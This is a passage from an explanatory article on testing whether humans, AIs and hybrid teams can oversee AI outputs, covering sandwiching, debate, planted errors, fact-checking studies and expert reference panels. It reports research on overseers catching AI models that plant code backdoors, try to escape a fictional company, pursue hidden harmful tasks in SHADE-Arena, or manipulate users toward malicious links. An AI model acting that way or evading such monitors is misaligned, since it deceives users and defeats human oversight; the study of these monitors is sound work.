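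A sandwiching experiment measures oversight at one gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens as that gap grows. AI models played games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from getting past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden flaw, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

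The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated Houdini and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, estimated from a public ranking of chatbots. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor.

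One response to a large gap is to oversee in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the Houdini is 800 points more capable in general, but the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. With a single check, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of success. If the gap is split into two 400-point steps, each check has a 50% chance, so both succeed 25% of the time. If the game gives neither side an advantage, adding a stage lowers the chance of success. For a total gap of 400 points, it falls from 9% with one check to about 6% with two.

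Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it fell further as the gap grew. The judge in Debate chooses between two sides, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

These projections come from single-stage games and assume that failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The models were also following instructions to act deceptively. No humans played, so the percentages don't predict how well a human-AI team would do. They are still a reason to repeat a sandwiching experiment with several models of increasing strength, since a gain that shrinks with each stronger model may soon disappear.

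### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert errors into outputs from the task they care about and see whether the team finds them. They know where these errors are, even if nobody knows whether the rest of the output is correct. This removes much of the difference in subject matter between the experiment and the real task. A 2026 project on Manifund, a funding site, planned to use such "tampers" to help build datasets for identifying harm in AI conversations. Its target was tasks on which people and AIs are each less than 70% accurate.

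Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The backdoors in the study by Engels and colleagues had to pass automated tests, but people could often spot them at once. A planted error is also usually a small change, such as a wrong number, while a natural one may be a bad assumption that affects the whole argument. And if half the outputs contain planted errors, people may search harder than they would when errors are rare.

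Planted errors can also hide the blind spots that AIs share. A natural error in an AI's answer is one that the AI failed to avoid or correct, so a similar AI checker may well miss it too. An error that a person inserts has not been selected in this way, so the AI checker may look better than it is, and the experiment may underestimate how much a human could add.

False alarms are also hard to count, because a report with no planted error may still contain a natural one. Suppose researchers plant errors in 50 of 100 reports, and the team flags 15 of the 50 unaltered reports. The false alarm rate appears to be 15 out of 50, or 30%. But if 10 of those 15 reports contained natural errors that the researchers hadn't noticed, and the other 40 unaltered reports were sound, the rate is actually 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.

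A team that misses many planted errors probably needs improvement. Finding them all is weaker evidence, because the natural errors may be harder.

### When the AI passes the experts

A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the AI, and in some fields there are fewer and fewer of them. Leading models now score about as well on MMLU as Bowman and colleagues assumed a committee of experts would, so their 2022 experiment would no longer work with these models.

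Researchers can recreate the gap by withholding information from the judges. In several debate experiments, the judges couldn't read the story that the questions were about, so anyone who had read it could serve as the expert. But lacking information is different from lacking understanding. A person may be able to check a quotation from a hidden story but unable to follow an advanced proof, even when they can read all of it. The New York University team chose programming partly for this reason.

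Experts may be able to rule out some answers even when none of them can identify the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that cross several fields, where a cardiologist might know only that an option from cardiology is wrong. Suppose each question has four options, and researchers pick one at random and ask a specialist whether it is wrong. If the specialist rules it out, it is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, so it will match a wrong answer from the AI about a third of the time. If specialists reject the AI's answer on 10% of the questions where they rule something out, the AI is wrong about 30% of the time.

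The same calculation works for a human or a team, so researchers can compare all three without knowing the full answers. It requires multiple-choice questions and a randomly chosen option. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also discusses complications such as biased or uncertain specialists and overlapping fields.

In mathematics, computers can provide an answer key even when no expert can. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It tests each step against fixed logical rules, so nonsensical reasoning can't pass just because the conclusion is correct. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which its model Claude wrote in the language Lean over 11 days, largely on its own. Researchers could ask a team to judge new mathematical claims and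 later score its verdicts against formal proofs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that an earlier informal argument for it was sound. A claim with no known formal proof may still be true, so an answer key can mark a claim false only with a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Most work that people want to oversee, such as medical advice or research plans, can't be turned into formal statements.

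New experiments may soon compare human, AI and hybrid judges more systematically. Rishub Jain, who led the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, helped start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to rank all three on a leaderboard, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). The leaderboard is intended partly to find out where human input is most valuable. A hybrid might, for example, call in a person when the AI is unsure. The founders accept that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge.

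Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects that general benchmarks reveal little about specific uses. She points out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. A judge that ranks first on the leaderboard's tasks may do worse on a task without an answer key. Developers who keep adjusting their judges to climb the ranking would also be checking them against the key repeatedly. Sampura could limit this by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

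## What have experiments with a hidden answer key found?

In the meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, human-AI combinations did significantly worse than their best member working alone.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises how results varied around this average. Human-AI combinations tended to do worse than their better member at making decisions, and better at creating content. They usually fell short of the AI when the AI was the better member, and beat both members when the humans were better. Oversight often falls into the category with losses in both comparisons, since judging an output is a decision and the AI is often the better judge. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction, so the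 losses may not carry over to newer systems.

An early oversight experiment fits the pattern. CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that wrote critiques of code, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people who knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that scored 75% alone. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments showed no overall advantage, although it helped on the questions that the model got wrong. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

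The same researchers reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat model had beaten both the people alone and the model alone. On the exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. A team can beat both members this way without anyone catching an error by reasoning about it, and the gain will shrink as models come to know what people know. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that longer conversations led to more wrong answers.

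### A gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues found complementarity on a decision task where the AI alone did better than the humans alone, a case in which the meta-analysis would predict a loss. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

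They also had 475 people judge the sentences without the AI's help. These people came from an online recruitment site and were not selected for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 judgments on average.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. A majority vote of the people raised their score to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote in this round, which is still below the AI.) The researchers then combined the two by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the people's majority vote otherwise.

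The rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to the people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the hybrid's overall gain of 1.6 percentage points over the AI, which brought its score to 89.3%.

### Why the AI's verdict made people worse

In a second round, the researchers tested whether AI assistance could improve the human part of the hybrid. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of about 72 people. This table shows how often individuals in three of the ten groups were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

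| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row, using the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right and worst when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it, following its mistakes and getting more sentences wrong than they would have alone. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Assistance would have helped overall on sentences where the AI was very likely to be right, but the rule had selected sentences on which it was wrong about 40% of the time.

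The evidence-only version showed people the pages the AI had found and let them draw their own conclusions. Those pages could be useful even when the AI's verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict without its reasoning or a confidence score did not cause significant over-reliance, but showing it with a confidence score did. People seem to have followed the AI most when they had some reason to believe it.

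Every version warned people that the AI could be misleading, but this didn't prevent over-reliance. The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but these people over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts just as much. Another group saw two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This group did not over-rely on the AI, but it also didn't benefit when the AI was right, and it scored 64.9% overall. These people had twice as much to read as any other group and may have skipped it.

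Evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine forms to test, one p-value this low could easily occur by chance. The second round had also produced too few judgments per sentence for majority votes to help, so the researchers collected more evidence-assisted judgments from 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%.

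### What happened when people had practice

Part of that last gain may come from experience, because the 264 people could include anyone from the earlier rounds, while the 89.3% hybrid used first-round judgments. A third round allowed a fairer comparison because the researchers launched the assisted and unassisted versions at the same time and recruited for both from the same, now more practised, pool.

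| What people saw | Hybrid accuracy in the third round |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of this, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

The hybrid reached 90.3% when the people were practised but had no assistance, so practice could explain about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. When people had equal experience, the evidence added only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

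Unassisted individuals now judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the second round and slightly above what people had previously achieved with the evidence. They had probably learned to find much of what the assistant had been finding for them. The AI had not improved, so following it now hurt their accuracy more. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

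The hybrid without assistance still beat the AI by 2.6 points in this round. So in this study, dividing the work between the AI and people gave a more lasting gain than showing people the AI's work. An organisation that tests an assistant on new raters should test it again a few months later.

### Two weaknesses: the threshold and the gold labels

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they scored the hybrid, which tends to overstate the hybrid's accuracy. The bias is probably small, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, and in the third round the best threshold for unassisted votes scored only 0.1 points more than 62% did. But that round reused the same 280 sentences and AI verdicts. If the AI happened to do unusually badly on those sentences, collecting new human judgments on them would not reveal it, and the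 hybrid would have to be tested on new sentences.

The gold labels are a more serious concern. Each was the majority vote of three people specially trained in fact-checking. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate. Still, the fact-checkers and the online raters may make the same mistakes, for example by trusting the same misleading web page. When they do, the raters' wrong answer is scored as correct, and any correct answer from the AI is scored as wrong.

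About 15 such labels, or 5% of the 280 sentences, could erase the first result. The people beat the AI by about 30 sentences, and correcting one of these labels takes a point from the people and gives one to the AI. Erasing the evidence-assisted vote's lead of about 67 sentences would take about 34.

If each trained rater erred independently on 15% of these difficult sentences, the majority of three would be wrong on about 6% of them, or 17 sentences. The gain would disappear only if nearly all 17 errors favoured the people. Some would probably favour the AI, which had learned from demonstrations written by another group of human fact-checkers and might share their mistakes. The most useful check would be for stronger experts to re-examine the sentences among the 280 on which the people and the AI disagreed, since those sentences determine the result.

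### A much smaller gain across nine sources

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hybrid on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions about long stories, reasoning puzzles, expert-level science questions and factual questions. Three of the sources contained conversations or records of AI agents at work, and the judge had to decide whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini was the AI judge and answered each item 20 times, and 420 people also answered without seeing its output.

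The researchers dropped one source because the AI scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the confidence thresholds and scored the hybrid on the other 952, which avoids the first weakness of the fact-checking study.

On those 952 items, the people's majority vote scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's gain over the AI was four items, three of them factual questions that called for a web search and one a science question. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect of this size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive. The result is therefore compatible with either no gain or a small one.

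People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, but a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored almost 78%. The hybrid achieved less than a twentieth of that potential gain because the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

The AI's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes on the suspicious-behaviour tasks. If you picked one item that the AI got right and one that it got wrong, the chance that it was more confident about the first was about 50%. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. Yet these tasks also had some of the most promising differences between people and the AI. In one set, people noticed when an assistant manipulated a user into looking up a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. A rule based on the type of threat might have worked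 better than one based on confidence, though the researchers spotted this pattern only after seeing the answers.

The answer key for one of these sources, SHADE-Arena, is also questionable. Its records show AI agents doing an ordinary task, such as managing accounts, and some agents also attempt a hidden harmful one. The key marked a record as deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task, so a judge who noticed a failed attempt could lose a point. The people scored 42.2% on this source and the AI scored 57.8%. Calling every record deceptive would have scored about 67%, because the key marked 71 of the 106 records that way.

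Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on items where the AI had low confidence. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is effectively equal to the AI's 37.7% given that there were only 122 items. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on items it had answered incorrectly. The researchers call this over-reliance, though it is milder than in the fact-checking study, where people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than if they had worked alone.

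In the second, the AI split each item into smaller questions and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This helped with factual questions that required several separate searches, but failed on every suspicious-behaviour item. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI split the item into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

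### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, people received the cases the AI was least sure about, but they did better than the AI on those cases in only one study.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
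| Hybrid without assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |

When confidence was low, people gained on the AI by a similar amount in both studies. In the first, they went from 7 points behind the AI to 11 points ahead, a shift of 18. In the second, they went from 19 points behind to 2.5 behind, a shift of about 17. The larger initial gap in the second study therefore seems to explain much of the difference in the final results. The comparison between the studies is rough because Xu and colleagues chose the least confident items within each source, not across the whole set.

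The tasks explain part of that initial gap. Someone with a search engine and no special training can often check a factual sentence, but can't solve a graduate-level chemistry problem. On the factual search questions, which most resemble the earlier study, the hybrid beat the AI by 1.7 points, close to the 1.6 points Jain and colleagues found. That lead amounts to only three questions out of 180, so it only weakly suggests that the earlier result replicates.

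The human baselines also differed. Xu and colleagues let people use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the "unassisted" answers may contain AI errors. That would leave fewer cases where people could correct the AI. The threshold in the first study was chosen on the scoring data, which gave it an advantage, while the thresholds in the second came from small calibration sets and may not have been the best ones for the test items.

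### Debate experiments in 2026

Researchers usually test whether a judge does better with debate than without it. This doesn't show whether the judge does better than the AI alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one randomly assigned statement and answered the person's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

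The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is relative to people's own earlier answers, not to the accuracy of an AI working alone. The people who saw debates began below 50%, so guessing again would have raised their average score to 50%. With roughly a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave a stronger result, and group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate.

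The same study also tested AI models as judges. Five commercial models, with no debate to read and no instructions to adopt a particular belief, chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time. A person would have been much more likely to get the right answer by asking any of these models than by reading the debate. The models may have known many of the facts from training, which would also have left debate with less to add. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant. The researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them, so this answer key may contain errors too.

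Debaters might help a judge more if they could change their minds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two AI consultants look for the exact point on which they disagreed, then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model judged the result. On expert-level questions, it was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

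That comparison is between two ways of helping the judge, so it doesn't show that the judge adds anything to the consultants. The setup includes only questions on which the consultants initially disagree and one of them is right, so their scores add up to 100%. If the better consultant were right on 65% of the questions, always trusting it would beat the judge. Jiang and colleagues' theory also suggests that the result depends mainly on the consultants, because the judge almost always accepts their answer once they agree.

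*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, allows a comparison with the AI alone. In its programming and logic experiments, a critic agreed or disagreed with a model's solution before a weaker model judged it. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score.

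Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings of models, compared with letting the judge hear only from the model that wrote the solution. A simpler prompt for the judge cut one of these gains to 7 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate made no measurable difference, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the objections without testing them.

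But in the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had caught up with the best AI in the team without clearly beating it. Judges got almost all the benefit from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in one successful pairing with a model as large as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3, because the stronger judge could already find most errors without a critic.

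## Can held-out experts stand in for the answer key?

When a task has no answer key, researchers can ask outside experts to judge the same cases, then score the team and its members against the experts' verdicts. The verdicts serve as the reference standard, the best available substitute for the truth. Medical researchers often do this for conditions such as dementia and heart failure, which no single test can diagnose conclusively. The experts should be held out, meaning they take no part in the team's work and the AI hasn't learned from their labels.

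### How a panel settles an answer

Suppose a company wants to know whether a nurse working with an AI checker judges a medical chatbot's statements better than the AI checker alone. It collects 1,000 statements and recruits three doctors to decide the correct answers, a process called adjudication. Before the doctors start, the company writes down what counts as an inaccurate statement, which sources the doctors may use and how they will handle disagreements. If it chose these rules after seeing the results, it could pick the ones that favoured the team.

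The doctors see each statement and the conversation it came from, but not the verdict of the team or the AI checker. Sometimes they have to see the competing answers, for instance when they must decide whether the team or the AI wrote the better critique. The company then removes the names and shuffles the order. It also checks the wording for clues to who wrote each one, because a doctor who recognises an AI's style may trust that critique more, or less, than a nurse's.

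Each doctor first records a verdict alone and notes how certain they are. When the verdicts differ, the doctors vote or discuss the statement. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one of them noticed, but a forceful colleague can also talk the others out of a correct verdict. Anonymous written comments reduce that risk. If the doctors still can't agree, the company records the statement as unresolved and keeps their separate verdicts. Some weeks later, it can give them a sample of the same statements again to see whether their verdicts change.

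Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*. Three physicians who took no part in the main experiment each marked the tumours on 30 brain scans. They accepted any tumour that at least two had marked, and met to discuss those that only one had marked.

Published studies often leave out such details. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies and found that 67 (83%) omitted key information about how the panel worked. Only 29 reported how the panel handled disagreements, and 24 that its members judged cases individually before deciding together. Of the 63 studies that gave the size of the panel, 29 used just two experts, who can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. Many studies described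 the result as a "consensus diagnosis" without explaining how the experts reached consensus.

### What voting and discussion add

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a second panel would reproduce the first panel's answers. Nine radiologists, divided into two groups that never communicated, examined 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Three radiologists from each group read each image independently. When readers in the same group disagreed, they exchanged anonymous written comments online, and a majority vote settled any remaining disputes.

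The table shows how closely the two groups' answers agreed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labels are completely unreliable. In the last column, a finding counts as present if at least one of a panel's three readers marked it.

| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, after discussion | Panels, one reader is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
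| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Majority voting improved agreement on all six findings. Discussion then made a large difference for only two, fractures and fluid in the lungs. A small fracture is easy to miss but hard to deny once someone points it out. In the group whose discussions the researchers traced in detail, the readers eventually marked every disputed fracture as present. A majority vote would have discarded those that only one reader noticed.

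Counting a fracture as present whenever one reader marked it produced about the same agreement without any discussion. This rule worked badly for cloudy areas, because readers could see them but disagreed about what they were. An expert panel checking AI outputs will probably face both kinds of disagreement. If one expert finds a calculation error, the others can confirm it in a minute, and outvoting that expert would be a mistake. If the experts disagree about whether a summary is misleading, they may first need a clearer definition of "misleading".

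Agreement on nodules fell after discussion. One group had become more likely to answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as "present". Keeping uncertain answers in a separate category would have avoided this.

The panels settled 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds of comments, but they often settled them differently. After discussion, one panel still reported 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for each finding except fractures. On one X-ray, both panels discussed whether there was air around the lung and came to opposite conclusions, so at least one agreed on a wrong answer. An organisation with a single panel would see only that panel's consensus, but giving a sample of cases to a second panel would show how much the answers depend on who is on the panel.

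Labels that a second panel reproduces can still be wrong. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans or other evidence to confirm the findings, so they measured agreement, not accuracy. If a fracture can't be seen from the front, two panels looking at the same frontal X-ray will agree that it isn't there.

### When errors in the reference are harmless, and when they are not

An imperfect panel can still identify the better judge if its errors are unrelated to those of the judges it scores. Suppose a judge is right on a share *a* of cases and the panel is wrong on a share *e*. With only two possible verdicts, the judge matches the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

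measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Subtracting the member's measured accuracy from the team's removes the first *e*, which leaves:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If the panel errs on 10% of cases, a team that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%, and a member that is truly 85% accurate scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the team still scores higher, as it would with any panel that is right more than half the time. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so researchers would need roughly 1.6 times as many cases to measure it equally reliably.

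If they know the panel's error rate, they can also undo the shrinkage, here by dividing the measured 4 points by 0.8. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven published methods for correcting a medical test's measured performance when the accuracy of the reference is known. Most panels' accuracy is unknown because measuring it would take a better reference.

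More seriously, the panel's errors may not be independent. Suppose a team is truly right on 90% of 1,000 cases and a human working alone is right on 88%. The experts make the same mistake as the human on 50 of the cases that only the team gets right, and they are right on the other 950 cases.

| | Truth | According to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 800 |
| Only the team right | 100 | 50 |
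| Only the human right | 80 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| **Team's accuracy** | **90%** | **85%** |
| **Human's accuracy** | **88%** | **93%** |

The team's 2-point lead has become an 8-point deficit, although the experts are 95% accurate. Each shared mistake counts twice, so 10 of them would have erased the lead of 20 cases. If the experts had erred independently on 5% of cases, the lead would have shrunk only to 1.8 points.

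The gold labels in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study carried the same risk. In the chatbot example, a panel of doctors may reject a correct verdict from the team because it contradicts their training. Adding experts of the same kind won't help much, because they will tend to repeat the error.

Giving experts better evidence can help. Bertens and colleagues found that 21 studies gave their panels information from patients' follow-up, which can reveal a disease that nobody could see at first. But some patients don't return, and those who do may have had different tests, so the quality of the reference can vary from case to case. The company with the medical chatbot might similarly look up the original trial behind a disputed statement instead of asking another doctor. Such checks matter most where the team and the member disagree.

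### One team, two references

In the sleep study, people with AI help did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. That result depended on the reference used for scoring. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also reports results for the same work scored against a different standard.

Eight professional scorers marked arousals in parts of two overnight recordings, then reviewed their marks with the AI's suggestions. Their marks were compared with two references. The first was the original clinical scoring, from the same hospital dataset as the AI's training labels. The second was a consensus of nine people's marks, which combined the original clinical scoring with the eight participants' unaided marks. A statistical method grouped marks close together in time and gave more weight to scorers who seemed more reliable.

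The researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 when the marks match the reference exactly and falls when a scorer misses events or adds extra ones.

| | Clinical scoring | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Humans with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

AI help raised the average score by 0.13 under the clinical scoring (the rounded averages in the table differ by 0.14) but made practically no difference under the consensus scoring. The AI was clearly the best under the clinical scoring but ranked last under the consensus scoring, although its 0.06 deficit there was not statistically significant.

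The number of events explains much of this. In these recordings, the clinical scoring contained 160 arousals, the consensus contained only 76, and the AI marked 210. After seeing the AI's suggestions, people marked an average of 154 arousals, up from 108. Many of the added marks matched arousals in the clinical scoring but counted as false alarms under the stricter consensus.

Neither reference was held out. The clinical scoring favoured the AI, which had learned to imitate that style of marking, and the consensus favoured the unaided humans, whose own marks had helped to create it. The researchers call the consensus the more neutral standard, but it isn't a fair way to judge whether a person improved by changing their original marks. A cleaner test would use scorers who had neither taken part in the experiment nor labelled the AI's training data.

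Even then, the scorers would have to agree on how strict to be. The nine people's marks agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so a new panel might choose yet another standard. A hospital that only wants its staff to follow its existing practice could reasonably use its own clinical scoring. The hospital would have evidence that the AI brings people's scoring closer to that practice, but not that it makes them better at finding arousals.

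### When the judged system helps to write the reference

Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, compared a commercial AI with 11 specialists on X-ray studies of 50 dogs and cats. For each possible finding, such as a mass or an enlarged bone, the correct answer was whatever the majority of observers, including the AI, had reported. The AI scored 90.2% and the best specialist 91.0%, and the researchers concluded that the AI had performed almost as well.

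In a commentary with the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called this circular, because the AI had helped decide whether its own answers were correct. Each X-ray study had between five and six radiologists' reports on average, so the AI's vote could decide the answer. If six radiologists split three to three, the AI would be scored as correct whichever way it voted.

The radiologists' own votes counted towards their scores too, so the circularity probably raised everyone's accuracy. We can't tell from the published scores whether it helped the AI more. Overall accuracy was also a weak test, because 84% of the findings were normal and an observer who called everything normal would have scored 84%. The AI detected only 68.8% of the abnormalities, fewer than every radiologist except one.

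The simplest remedy is to leave the judged system out of the vote. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend the same when researchers combine several imperfect medical tests into a reference. To compare a team with its members, researchers need to leave out the team and all its members. If they left out only the one they were scoring, they would score each against a slightly different panel, and the gap in scores might come from the panels.

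An AI can also influence the reference without voting. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026), three senior radiologists decided whether patients had a blood clot in the lungs. They discussed a case again if they disagreed with one another or if the AI disagreed with a radiologist. When the radiologists agreed with one another but not with the AI, discussing the case again could raise the AI's score but never lower it, because the AI would be marked wrong unless they changed their minds. Some of those changes may have been real corrections, but the radiologists had no similar prompt to reconsider cases where they and the AI had made the same mistake.

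In *A real-world clinical validation for AI-based MRI monitoring in multiple sclerosis* (2023), experts saw the AI's output. The study compared an AI with a radiology report and a human image analyst. If all three agreed about a scan, the researchers accepted the answer. Otherwise, two experts looked at the scan and all three outputs. The outputs had different formats, so the experts could tell which method had produced each one. As a safeguard, a third expert reviewed a random sample of more than a quarter of the scans whose overall result was in dispute. Redrawing the outputs in one format might have hidden their sources from the experts.

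A panel that sees the AI's verdicts can end up marking the team's valid corrections as errors. Suppose the three doctors in the chatbot example see the AI checker's verdicts on 1,000 statements and adopt 30 of its mistakes. The AI's measured accuracy rises by 3 points. If the nurse had led the team to correct 20 of those mistakes, the doctors would mark the 20 corrections as errors and the 10 uncorrected mistakes as right answers. The team's measured accuracy would fall by 1 point, and its lead over the AI would shrink by 4 points.

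Expertise doesn't necessarily protect a panel from this. In the sleep study, professional scorers who reviewed their work with the AI added many marks but rarely deleted any. Judged against the consensus, they couldn't reliably tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. One scorer, whose false alarms rose from 156 to 236, told the researchers that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Experts may also ask a chatbot about a difficult case on their own. The instructions should either forbid this or require them to record it, especially if the chatbot is related to the AI under test.

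Experts who can't see the AI's work may miss evidence it contains. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, which two of the 81 studies used. The experts first judge a case without the output of the system under test, then see it and judge again. Researchers keep both verdicts and can calculate the team's gain under each. If the two gains differ sharply, they can examine the cases on which the experts changed their minds. Reading a trial that the AI found is a better reason for a doctor to switch than the AI's confident tone.

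### Cases the experts cannot settle

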